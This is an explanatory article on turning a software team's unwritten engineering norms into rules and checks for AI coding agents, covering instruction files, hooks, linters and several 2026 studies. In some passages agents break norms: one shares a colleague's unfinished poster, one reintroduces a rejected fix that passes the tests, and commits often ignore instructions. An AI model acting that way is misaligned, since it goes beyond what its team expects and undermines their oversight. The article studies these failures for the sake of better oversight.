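# Turning unwritten engineering norms into machine-checkable rules for AI agents

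## What unwritten engineering norms are, and why AI agents need them written

An engineering norm is a shared expectation about how a team builds, changes and runs its software. Companies write some of these expectations in handbooks and enforce a few with software, but many exist only as employees' habits. For example, nobody releases to production (the live system that customers use) late on a Friday, except for an urgent fix. Anyone who wants to change a database schema (the definition of the tables and columns that hold the data) asks the database team first. Anyone who creates a new service (a separately running program that does one job within a larger system) copies the folder layout of existing services.

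The team could explain each norm if asked. If a release breaks at five on a Friday, the people who could repair it are already leaving. Other programs may read the column that a developer is about to rename. A familiar layout helps engineers find the settings of a service they have never opened. Teams could leave these reasons unsaid as long as everyone doing the work had learned them. But AI agents now write, review and release software too. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, proposing actions that software carries out and reading the results. It has not learned these reasons from the team's past failures, such as a bad release last month.

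### From habit to control

A *tacit norm* is a way of working that a team expects and applies but has not written down. It becomes a *written norm* once someone writes it down for others to read, though applying it may still take a lot of judgement. A *machine-checkable rule* is precise enough for a program to check whether an action or change complies.

A *control* is a measure that an organization operates to keep a risk low and can show is working. Auditors look for controls, and the Institute of Internal Auditors' guide *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026) includes a list of risks, controls and questions for this purpose. A control doesn't have to be software, so a release manager who reads every request counts as one. A rule written in a file, however precise, is not a control if nothing runs it.

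| Norm | As a sentence | As a rule a program can decide | As a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday releases | No late Friday releases except urgent fixes | After a set hour on Friday, a release needs the label "urgent" | The release tool applies the rule and logs each refusal |
| Schema changes | Ask the database team before you change the schema | A change to a schema file needs an approval from a member of that team | The code-hosting site blocks the merge until the approval arrives |
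| Service layout | New services follow the layout of existing ones | A new service's folder contains a fixed set of subfolders and files | An automatic test fails when one is missing |

The rules in the table lose some of the norms' meaning. "Late" has become a fixed hour, and "urgent" has become a label that anyone in a hurry can attach. Under the schema norm, engineers were expected to have a conversation, but the rule requires only a click, which a busy database engineer may give without reading. A service can pass the layout rule with all the right folders and the wrong things in them. Some companies avoid the layout problem with service templates, ready-made skeletons that start a new service on what Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, calls a "golden path". She adds that teams often struggle to take in later updates to the template.

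### The norms that organizations already write down

One family of norms, those for changing running systems, has long been written down. *Change management* is the procedure by which people request, assess, approve and record such changes. Much of its vocabulary comes from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, whose Version 5 calls it "change enablement". ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* reproduces a definition that gives its aim as maximizing the number of successful changes by assessing risks, authorizing changes and managing their schedule. ITIL sorts changes into three classes, and ServiceNow's *Change types*, the manual for a product that processes change requests, follows it.

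A *standard change* is low-risk, common and pre-approved. Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* gives the examples of adding memory and replacing a failing router with an identical working one. Stanford University IT's *Change Types* requires a change to go through the normal procedure at least three to five times without trouble before it becomes standard. A template then fixes the steps and leaves at most a few variables open, such as a server name or a version number.

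A *normal change* gets its own assessment and approval. At Stanford, it needs technical approval, business approval and the consent of a change advisory board, a standing group that reviews proposed changes. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, ITIL 4 encourages organizations to spread approval authority out, for instance to peer reviewers or automated tests.

An *emergency change* restores a failed service or closes a dangerous security hole. At Stanford, engineers make the change first, and the formal record, review and approval come afterwards. Atlassian reasons that a lengthy review would carry more risk than a quick fix. The Friday norm is a small, informal version of the same scheme, and its exception for urgent fixes serves as the emergency class.

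Standard changes come closest to machine-checkable rules because someone has already set their conditions. In *Change enablement in the cloud*, AWS argues that automated testing and rollback let an organization treat many deployments as standard changes that it would once have handled as normal changes. AWS sells tools for this, but the argument holds without them, because small, frequent changes that a program can undo need less scrutiny than large, rare ones.

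Organizations share the names of the classes more than they agree on what belongs in each. Atlassian gives a security patch as an example of an emergency change. At Stanford, a patch version can be a variable in a standard template, and a security fix counts as an emergency only when the issue is critical. Knowing ITIL is therefore not enough to know how a given company expects a patch to be handled. Many teams have no scheme. Alstrom (2026), in *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement*, writes that small organizations without the capacity for review boards or detailed documentation often rely on ad hoc decisions.

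### What people cannot say, and what they merely have not said

Lack of time partly explains why engineering norms go unwritten. A deeper explanation is that there are "things that we know but cannot tell", as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride perfectly well while holding a false theory of it. She attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular adjustments without attending to them. If she turned her full attention to the adjustments, she would be unable to keep riding.

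Polanyi found the same structure in expert judgement. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but learns to recognize the disease only by practising at the bedside under a teacher. Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to say all they know about it, because a pupil who succeeds discovers what the teacher's instructions always leave out.

An experienced engineer can glance at a proposed change and sense trouble, much like Polanyi's diagnostician. If every unwritten norm depended on this kind of tacit judgment, turning them into rules would be nearly impossible.

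The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book, Collins divides it into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid for ordinary reasons, such as when someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear ("mismatched saliences"). Collins had studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, and he concluded much later that a lot of what they could learn only from one another was relational. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, and people could in principle spell it out too.

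*Collective* tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) summarizes the idea as knowledge that is located in society and that the individual draws on. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind explicit "as far as we can foresee", but he leaves open that some genius may yet manage it. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable is left to people who share the standard. The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they feel alike to a learner because each requires time with someone who already knows.

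Engineering norms divide fairly well along these lines. The layout norm is almost entirely relational, since people left it unsaid because it was obvious to them. So is most of the schema norm, which amounts to knowing that a database team exists and wants to hear about changes. These norms involve almost no bodily skill. The collective part is the meaning of words like "urgent". Whether a broken discount code justifies a release at four on a Friday depends on what this company has come to treat as serious, and its engineers know this in much the same way that the baker knows what an acceptable loaf is.

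Relational knowledge can become rules once somebody states it, but collective knowledge cannot, at least not directly. Whoever writes a rule for collective knowledge has to leave the judgement with a person or replace it with a substitute, as the "urgent" label does. Böckeler, writing from practice, similarly concludes that the software around an agent can make explicit only some of what a developer's experience supplies.

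Language models have trained on text by people who do share a social life, so a current model would probably make a sensible guess about whether a dead checkout page is urgent, but its guess would reflect software teams in general. Garg (2026), in *Patterns for Reducing Friction in AI-Assisted Development*, calls the default output of coding assistants "the average of the internet". In his typical case, the assistant writes for one web framework when the project uses another, and puts files in a folder where the team does not keep them. The code itself is sound, but the assistant lacked relational knowledge that the team could have written down in one sentence for each point.

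### How an agent works, and where a norm can enter

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
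2. The model receives the prompt and returns either a message for the user or a request for a *tool call*, a single action such as running a command.
3. The harness carries out the tool call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until it returns a message with no tool call.

Anthropic, which makes the rival agent Claude Code, documents the same loop with an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It requests the contents of two files, then an edit and a second test run. All three tests pass, and the model reports the fix in a sentence. The harness makes no decisions in this loop, and GitHub describes the corresponding part of its own agent as "purely mechanical".

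The accumulated text is the agent's *context*, and its maximum size is the context window. When a long session approaches this limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary, which can omit detailed instructions from early in the session. A new session starts with none of the earlier conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

A team can therefore put a norm into the text that the model receives, or into the harness, which sits between the model's proposal and the action. The text is usually an *instruction file* in the repository, which holds a project's code and its history. AGENTS.md, an open format for such files, is used in more than 60,000 open-source projects. Its sample file includes the commands for running tests and an instruction to add tests for any code the agent changes, even if nobody asked. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, and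 can read AGENTS.md instead. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", so they influence the model's proposals but don't block any actions.

A *hook* can block a tool call. It is a script that the harness runs before or after the call. In Anthropic's guide to hooks, a script that runs beforehand receives the tool's name and arguments, and can deny the call, allow it or refer it to the user. One example protects a short list of sensitive files. When the model proposes an edit to one of them, the script finds the path on the list and blocks the edit. The model receives the reason, then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

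Other checks happen outside the agent. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code, which colleagues or other agents can read, comment on and approve. *Continuous integration* automatically builds and tests these proposals on a server separate from the author's machine. Both work the same way for changes written by people and by agents, so they suit the schema and layout rules, while the Friday rule should be checked closer to the release command.

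### Why a newcomer manages without the file

A person who joins the team faces the same norms and usually copes. Garg describes a colleague walking the newcomer through the code, explaining the conventions and the reasons behind past decisions, working with them on early tasks, and reviewing the results. Much of this learning is accidental. For example, the newcomer suggests a release on Friday afternoon, notices the silence, and asks why. Conversations like this usually correct mismatched saliences, because they reveal the gap and somebody fills it.

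Garg compares coding assistants to junior developers with "infinite energy but zero context". He writes from experience and offers his remedies as a hypothesis, but the way the loop works supports his diagnosis, because only the prompt and what the model learned in training can affect its next proposal. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of a product that OpenAI built entirely with agents, likewise concludes that what an agent cannot reach in its context "effectively doesn't exist", whether it is in a chat thread or in somebody's head. Lopopolo likens the agent to a new hire who joins three months after the team settled a question in chat. The comparison slightly understates the agent's disadvantage, because a new hire can also overhear colleagues and remember what they said from one week to the next.

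Agents have partial substitutes. Claude Code can ask the user questions, and it saves notes from corrections and loads part of them at the start of later sessions. But an agent needs some sign that it should ask, and breaking an unwritten norm often produces none. Renaming the column breaks no tests in the repository because the program that depended on it is somewhere else.

An agent can also learn from the code itself, though some of the three norms are much easier to learn this way than others. It can copy the layout of existing services by reading them in the repository, without any instruction. Lopopolo reports that Codex reproduces the patterns it finds, including the poor ones. The duty to ask the database team leaves hardly any trace in the code. The Friday norm shows up only as a release history with few entries late in the week, and an agent would need some reason to look for that.

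Anthropic advises teams to add to the instruction file whatever a new teammate would need to know and whatever the model has got wrong twice. Waiting for the second mistake is a low-risk way to find a norm about where folders go, but if the norm is not to release on Fridays, the team could spend two weekends fixing broken releases before writing it down.

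## Drawing unwritten norms out of a team

A team that learns its norms only from its agents' mistakes will find them slowly, and some only after a mistake has done damage. It can find many of them sooner by interviewing senior engineers or reading old review comments, incident reports and the code itself. Each source has gaps. Engineers describe what they remember doing, reviewers comment only on what they object to, and code shows what the team did but not whether anyone was happy with it.

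### Interviews

Garg (2026), in *Encoding Team Standards*, suggests interviewing the team's senior engineers. He would ask which architectural decisions nobody should make alone, which conventions they correct most often in generated code, which security checks they apply by instinct, what makes them reject a change at once, and how a clean refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour) differs from an over-engineered one. The answers translate fairly directly into instructions for an agent: for example, a frequent correction becomes a convention to check, and a reason for instant rejection becomes a critical check. Most of the questions are about what people do, so they are easier to answer than a request for "our standards".

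On one project, these conversations revealed that two senior engineers had different thresholds for calling a security concern "critical" rather than "important". Neither had noticed, because they reviewed different pull requests. The standard a developer had to meet therefore depended on who reviewed the code. To write a common instruction, the team had to agree on one threshold. Soon afterwards, a less experienced developer used the instruction in a review and caught a missing authorization check, a problem the team had previously caught only when a senior engineer happened to be reviewing. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that an interviewer can't assume the team already shares a norm.

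Interviews take time, and Garg thinks a team of fifteen almost certainly needs them but a team of five may not. They also depend on the interviewer knowing what to ask. *PRAXIS* (2026), which examines what coding agents fail to learn about a project, describes much tacit knowledge as agreements spread across several components. In its example, an agent submitted a tidy implementation that failed every test because it missed an agreement that appeared in neither the requirement nor the code it was calling. An interviewer who had never heard of the agreement would probably have missed it too.

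### Review comments

Review comments record norms when somebody breaks them. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a widely used web framework. A developer fixed duplicate database results by adding a call to `distinct()`. The fix passed every test, but developers later reverted it because it failed with one of the databases Django supports. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers of a new pull request compared three solutions and chose a different one. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to a recent agent, it used `distinct()` again and passed all the tests. The reasons not to use it were in the review thread.

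Pull request threads are hard to mine because a comment may raise several concerns, and discussion of one concern may span several pull requests. Yu and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to split threads into single suggestions and check whether the author adopted each one in the final code. It then groups suggestions about the same problem and states when each solution applies. The tool extracted 10,885 design constraints from six projects, and two experienced developers judged 90.4% of a sample of 374 to be valid. Finding where a constraint applies was harder. Human annotators kept 73% of the tool's 2,458 pairings of constraints with issues as well supported and relevant.

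Review comments can reveal a team's norms, but only where someone reviewed the code. Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Developers*, studied the mailing list where developers review changes to memory management in the Linux kernel. In a sample of replies from the past decade, people rather than automatic tools supplied 92.7% of the feedback, and 40% of it concerned design. But in the 2024 sample, 53.2% of proposed patches received no review, so the list has no review comments about any norms they broke. Lin and colleagues also turned discussions into rules and had a language model check new patches against them. The false positive rate was 35%, lower than without the rules but high enough that a person still has to read every report.

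In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) describe the daily use of rules mined from code review comments at GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company. Their system hides a reviewer's comment and gives a language model up to three attempts to review the same change. If the model makes the same point, the team doesn't need a rule for it. The model missed the point in 627 of 974 recorded tests. This suggests that much of what these reviewers knew was specific to their company, although earlier filters had already removed many of the less useful comments.

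The company collected 3,579 review threads and deployed 544 rules. Over 65 days, the reviewing agent ran at least once in the repositories of 464 rules. It cited 259 of them, and 94 produced a comment with a recorded code change. It never cited the other 205, and it's unclear from the logs whether a relevant situation never arose or the agent failed to open the rule.

Asada and colleagues also compared 12 rules with the threads behind them. Later comments had cited 56 clauses of these rules as reasons. Only 2 of the clauses were explicit in a thread, 38 added to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers could find no counterpart for the other 16. In one thread, a reviewer had suggested setting a minimum and maximum for the number of ids in a request. The model that drafted the rule added an explanation about resource use that grows with every element. Two months later, the reviewing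 agent cited that explanation to object to a notification inside a loop, and the system recorded a fix. The advice was sensible, but the original reviewer had not given it. A team that accepts mined rules without checking them against their sources may also be adopting norms that a model added.

### Incidents and repeated corrections

Incident reports, which teams write after an outage or a security failure, can supply a concrete reason for a norm, which review comments often lack. A report on a broken Friday release would explain who was unavailable and how long customers waited. But Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, estimates that only 10.8% of popular repositories with agent instructions cite an incident or other evidence in those instructions. Incident reports also miss the norms that work best, because a team that never releases on a Friday has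 no outage from a Friday release to write about.

Corrections reveal norms that nobody thought to mention. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of agents placed in office teams, an agent shared a participant's unfinished poster with colleagues because it was in the team folder. People would normally know to wait. But a single correction leaves the norm's scope unclear. The agent could learn not to share that poster, not to share unfinished work, or not to share anything from that folder without asking. Several similar corrections narrow it down. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that when a developer keeps reworking an agent's output in the same way, the agent could draft a general rule for the team to approve.

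Many developers already write rules by hand in response to an AI's mistakes. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects built with AI code editors and surveyed 99 practitioners. Of the practitioners, 48% said they add rules only when the AI makes mistakes, and 78% said they revise rules to correct its errors. But in the projects' histories, only 6% of the 504 rule changes with a clear reason were corrections, while more than half extended the rules or added background. Developers may remember the annoying cases best, or their commit messages may seldom mention the mistake that prompted a rule.

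### Existing code

Some norms are visible in the code even though nobody has stated them. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that proposes a norm from a few examples and then looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, several functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. The system first proposed that all such functions should do this. But the function that adds up a list returns its starting value, normally zero, and the one that joins text returns an empty string. The system then narrowed the norm to functions that pick one element, such as the first or the largest, all of which follow it. It also draws norms from written sources such as contribution guides. In a sample of its norms from both kinds of source, 86% were correct.

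A team's existing code is a poor guide to its norms when the team wants to change its habits. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 184 rules from instruction files about which parts of a program may import which others. Of these, 33 were already broken when they were written, usually by older code. These 33 rules described the architecture the team wanted. A tool that learned only from the code could have inferred that the forbidden imports were normal.

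### How OpenAI turned review comments into checks

The team behind OpenAI's agent-built product drew on several of these sources. It started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and allowed no hand-written code, so the engineers could correct a problem only by changing what was available to the agent. Lopopolo reports that after five months the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team began with three engineers directing the work and later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the product by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

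The engineers first tried putting all their guidance into one large AGENTS.md file. It took up context the agent needed for the task and the code, and the agent missed important constraints or pursued the wrong ones. The file presented so many instructions as important that none stood out. It also went out of date quickly, and a program could not easily check which parts were current or who was responsible for them. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works as a table of contents for a folder of documents on architecture, plans, security and other subjects. The agent starts with the short file and opens the documents it needs.

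New norms came from daily work. When an engineer left a review comment, restructured code or dealt with a bug that users had found, the team updated the documentation or built the lesson into a tool. Where documentation wasn't enough, the team turned the norm into a lint rule, which a program called a linter enforces by scanning source code for forbidden patterns. For example, each part of the product divides its code into a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and a linter rejects any dependency that runs the wrong way between layers. Other lint rules limit file size and set how programs write their logs.

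Because the linters were custom-made, the team could also put repair instructions in their error messages, and it did. If an agent adds a dependency that violates the layer order, for example, the message can describe the problem and where the code belongs. The model then receives the norm just after breaking it, when it is most useful, and the instruction takes up no context until then.

The engineers also learned from their own repeated corrections. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down the preferences behind these corrections, such as using shared tools instead of writing a new helper each time, and had agents search for violations and propose fixes.

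This is a company's account of its own product, and it has no comparison team. The engineers had no old code or established habits to uncover, so they were often deciding on norms rather than recovering them. Lopopolo cautions other teams not to expect the same autonomy from their agents without a similar investment in structure and tools.

### What teams write down

Most teams have done much less. In October 2026, Zarzycki checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top level of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 most-starred repositories, the share was 59.6%. The median set of instructions had 818 words. About three quarters of the sets had rules on code conventions, nearly as many on building and delivering the software, and two thirds on how the agent should work. The most common specific subject, in about half of the sets, was checking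 work before declaring it finished. The topic figures are approximate because language models assigned the topics, and in a small sample they agreed with a human reviewer on the broad subject only 43% to 50% of the time.

Some of the text in these instruction sets did not come from the team. About a third of the sets had text from a generator or another tool, shared paragraphs with other projects, or began in a change marked as AI-written. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 72% of practitioners said they generate rules with AI and then refine them. This is a quick way to describe a repository's folders and commands, but it is unlikely to produce the duty to ask the database team about schema changes unless somebody adds it.

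### Whether the important norms get lost

Drawing out a team's unwritten norms may preserve those that are easy to state and lose those that matter. The rules that Cai and colleagues collected seem to support this concern. Practitioners gave architecture and design the highest average importance, 4.16 out of 5, but it accounted for only 19% of the rules, compared with 26% each for code implementation and development workflow. Among individual categories, system architecture was rated highest, at 4.25, but accounted for under 3% of the rules, while the largest category, workflow conventions, was among those rated least important.

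The mismatch is weaker than it looks. All 25 categories had average ratings between 3.61 and 4.25, and none departed significantly from the overall relationship between importance and number of rules. Almost half of the projects had only one contributor, who had little need to write down norms for colleagues. The number of rules is also a crude measure of attention, since one rule about which layer of the code may call another can matter more than forty about formatting.

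There is also direct evidence that substantial norms can be recovered. Yu and colleagues excluded simple style rules and still found thousands of design constraints in review threads. *Hivemind* (2026) argues that most tacit workplace knowledge stays unshared for reasons such as lack of time, rather than because people hide it. If so, much of it should come out when somebody makes time to ask.

Putting a norm into a rule could still lose something from the original conversation. Asada and colleagues tested this with five rules and 20 constructed code changes. Ten of the changes contained a problem that the reviewing model should have reported in full. It did so for 3 with no added knowledge, 8 with the original review thread, and 10 with the extracted rule. Another five changes fell under an exception written into the rule. The model wrongly demanded a revision to four of these with the thread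 and two with the rule. The results give no sign that extraction removed the main point, but the samples are too small to show that the rule was better than the thread. The researchers also wrote the cases with the rules in view, which may have favoured the rules.

Reasons are easier to lose, and Zarzycki estimates that 74% of the directives in agent instructions come without one. It is not yet known whether adding reasons changes what agents do, but people use them to extend a norm to cases its author didn't foresee. An engineer who knows that the team avoids Friday releases because the people who could repair one are about to leave will also hold off the day before a public holiday, while an agent given only the rule about Fridays has no instruction to wait.

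## Which norms a program can check

Whether a program can check a written norm depends on what it has to inspect and what information it needs beyond the text of the rule. It may have to inspect the agent's own words, the contents of files, a single action or a sequence of actions. It may need no further information, some facts about the project, or some facts about the current task. A norm can be easy to check in one respect and hard in the other. For the service-layout norm, the program only has to inspect a list of folders, but someone has to specify which folders the team expects.

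### What the checker has to see

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, applied both questions to real instruction files before designing a system that enforces such rules in the operating system. In May 2026 they took 84 files from 64 popular GitHub projects, favouring recent AI-agent projects, and split them into 2,116 statements. They counted a statement as a policy if it required, forbade or set a condition on something the agent does. Of the statements, 1,361 (64%) were policies. The others described the project, for example by naming the web framework it uses.

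| What the checker must see | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |
| File contents | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
| One action | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| Several actions | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |

A conventional program can do little to check the 17% of norms in the first row, although another language model could judge some of them. Linters commonly check rules about file contents. A hook can check a rule about one action, such as deleting a file from a data folder, by inspecting the tool call before it runs.

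To check rules about several actions, a program has to keep track of what has already happened. A commit command looks the same whether or not the agent has run the tests, so the checker has to track whether the tests ran and passed, and whether anybody has edited the code since. Other rules of this kind require the agent to update the documentation when behaviour changes, or to work through a release checklist in order. In the survey, 81% of projects had at least one such rule, so a team that can check only single actions will usually have some rules it can't check.

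Language models assigned these labels, and human reviewers confirmed them in a sample of 100 statements. The mix could well differ in an older company codebase, because the survey favoured new projects about AI agents.

### What the checker has to know

Zheng and colleagues excluded policies about reasoning and style, which left 1,127 that a program could observe. Only 26.4% of these were self-contained, meaning that the text included every command, path and pattern the checker would need. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project and 9.4% on facts about the current task, so somebody had to supply those facts before this 73.6% could become working checks.

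"Never push to main" is classed as self-contained because it concerns one action and its text includes both the command and the branch (a separate line of work within the repository). This classification is slightly generous, since an agent can push without naming a branch, and the checker then has to look up which branch the agent is on. Some projects also call their main branch something else.

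To check "Run the full test suite before committing," a program needs access to several of the agent's actions and to the command that runs the project's full suite. The command may differ between projects, because some keep their slow tests separate. Somebody can look it up once and write it into the rule, which then works until the project changes its tests.

"Do not update dependencies without approval" concerns the outside libraries that a project relies on. A checker can detect the update from a single action, but it must also determine whether somebody has approved it. Approval depends on the current task and can't be written into the rule in advance, so the checker has to get it each time, from a record of approvals or by prompting someone.

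A program can sometimes enforce a norm by asking the user for approval. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, compared the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files with the controls built into Claude Code. One rule told the agent to commit and push only when asked. Yan counted it as enforceable because a setting can make Claude Code ask the user before it runs the command. The checker then doesn't need a record of earlier approvals, but it will also interrupt a user who has just asked for the push.

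Policies about several actions, which require a checker to remember the most, also tend to leave the most unstated. Zheng and colleagues found that 95% of them depended on the project or the task, compared with 58% of policies about file contents. Their figures imply that, from the text alone, a program could check only about 80 of the 607 policies about one or more actions.

He and colleagues, whose system infers unwritten norms from a repository, record each norm as a required behaviour, the files it governs, the condition that activates it and any exception. The Jinja project, for example, requires a changelog entry with every code change. An agent's patch for Jinja passed all 171 functional checks but had no such entry. A program could have caught the omission by checking which files the patch changed, provided it knew where the changelog was and which changes counted as code.

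### When the command is visible but the rule is not

A checker can match a command and still lack the information needed to apply a rule. Yan gives the example of a rule to run `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, only when cutting a release. Claude Code's permission settings can match the command but can't detect whether a release is under way, so they would have to block every use or ask for approval each time. The settings also can't enforce "never commit secrets", because they match commands and locations and don't check a commit's contents for passwords.

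Yan counted a security rule as matched only if a built-in control covered the whole rule, including its action, target, condition and approver. By this standard, 4.4% of the security rules had a match. Counting controls that matched only the command or path raised the share to about 16%. Both figures leave out hooks and other added code, so they understate what a program could check. For example, a secret scanner can search a commit for text that looks like a password. The method also missed about a third of the security rules in the files.

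A rule's wording did little to predict whether a control existed. A language model, labeling generously, found a match for 23% of the rules beginning with "never", 19% of those with "do not" and 11% of those with "only", with wide margins of error. "Never" can introduce a rule about one command or a rule about what a log entry means.

### When there is no exact test

Even a program with access to all the relevant information needs a definition of failure. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,759 rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects. They counted a rule as checkable only if they could describe failure without a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate". They also dropped duplicates and rules about things their test setup never produced, such as discussions with reviewers, which left 989 rules. Of these, 823 were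 requirements rather than recommendations, and a language model wrote a check for each.

Only 294 of the 823 checks determine exactly whether the agent followed the rule. The other 529 look for a sign that it probably did. For example, Django requires the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a full stop. The full stop is easy to check. For the tense, the check looks for a verb that ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. This crude method agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of the 3,661 messages whose verb had a distinct past form.

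Other checks are less reliable signs that a writer followed the norm. The Astropy project writes "astropy" for the software and "Astropy" for the organization behind it. A program can confirm that each mention uses one of the two spellings, but not that the writer chose the right one. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checks and on average accepted 87.2%, after weighting for project size. Their disagreements were mostly about checks that applied a rule too widely.

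A check may also lack the evidence it needs for a verdict. To confirm that a new test covers a bug, somebody has to run it on the code from before the fix and see it fail. If nobody has, Dang and colleagues' check gives no verdict. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns rules from users' corrections and likewise uses "unknown" when evidence is missing. Withholding the verdict seems a sensible default for a team, because a check that treats missing evidence as compliance will hide the cases that a person most needs to look at. The *TellOnce* system uses an ordinary program to check simple rules and a language model to check those that need interpretation. A clear rule without a reliable check stays as guidance for the agent, while an ambiguous one remains inactive.

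### Checking instructions against real commits

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to turn existing instructions into checks. The researchers gathered 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 public repositories. They matched each commit to the version of the instructions in force at the time, then narrowed the instructions down in stages.

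| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| A language model extracts possible instructions | 14,902 |
| The file states the instruction explicitly | 10,324 |
| It also describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Compliance is also observable in the files or other parts of a commit | 6,552 |
| A generated script passes the acceptance tests | 4,123 |
| At least one real commit is relevant to the script | 2,053 |

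The figure of 6,552 is an upper bound because the model that sorted the instructions labeled too many as observable. In a sample of 2,114 instructions that a researcher checked by hand, 27.7% met all three criteria, compared with 44.0% in the full set. At the sample's rate, the full set would contain roughly 4,000 observable instructions.

For each of the 6,552 instructions, a small model running on the researchers' own hardware wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test cases. Each test case paired an invented commit that followed the instruction with one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two test cases and another script passed most of the same ones. This produced scripts for 62.9% of the instructions. The rates for architecture (72.5%) and testing (67.5%) were higher, so the method wasn't limited to formatting rules. The rate for security was lower, at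 48.5%.

Scripts that passed these tests could still be wrong. A researcher compared 94 accepted scripts with the behaviour they were meant to check and found that 67 (71.3%) checked it faithfully. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule. If an instruction illustrated a naming convention with one filename, the script might require that filename everywhere.

If the 94 scripts are representative, the method produced a faithful check for about 45% of the instructions labelled observable (62.9% × 71.3%), or about 2,900. With a sample of this size, the 71.3% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which puts the overall share between 39% and 51%. The true share could also be higher, because many of the instructions without a script may never have been observable.

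A stronger model would probably do better. *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four newer models could recreate 113 real checks from Android's standard linter, given their descriptions. The models could see error messages and look up documentation, but could not see the tests used to evaluate their checks. Within five attempts, they produced passing checks for 57% to 85% of the descriptions, depending on the model. These descriptions were clearer than most team norms, since the researchers had removed any that left out behaviour the tests required. Of the generated checks that compiled but failed, 87% missed a violation. A team might not notice such a fault for a long time, because a missed violation produces no warning.

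### What the commits showed

Voria and colleagues could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents appeared to follow 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some but not all.

Part of this split comes from the small number of commits per instruction. The median was three, and 26.3% of the instructions had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. Among the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

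Checking more commits can't correct for a faulty script, though. A script that requires the filename from an example will make it look as if agents almost never follow the instruction, and one that is too lenient will make it look as if they always do. Leniency was common, as 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance when given a commit with no relevant files. So the researchers ran each script only on commits that touched the right type of file, but a commit can change a Python file without touching anything the instruction is about. The scripts also read whole files rather than the changed lines, so they could count somebody else's old code as an agent's violation. Some of these errors raise the rates and others lower them, and the researchers could not work out the net effect. The 37.3% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents ignore their instructions.

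The 54.4% is also uncertain because nobody knows what the agents would have done without the instruction. Some of the time they were probably just following common practice.

Two differences remained when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing (63.6% against 49.2%), and Copilot followed instructions more often than Claude Code (66.0% against 52.2%). The second difference may have little to do with the agents, because their instruction files contained different instructions and came from different projects.

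### Why the two surveys give different answers

Zheng and colleagues classed 83% of policies as observable, while Voria and colleagues classed 44.0% of instructions as observable, or 27.7% in the sample checked by hand. Some of the gap comes from different denominators. The lower figures are shares of everything the model extracted, including vague statements and ones that asked for no concrete action. Among the explicit instructions that described an action, the model classed 75% as observable, compared with 51% in the hand-checked sample.

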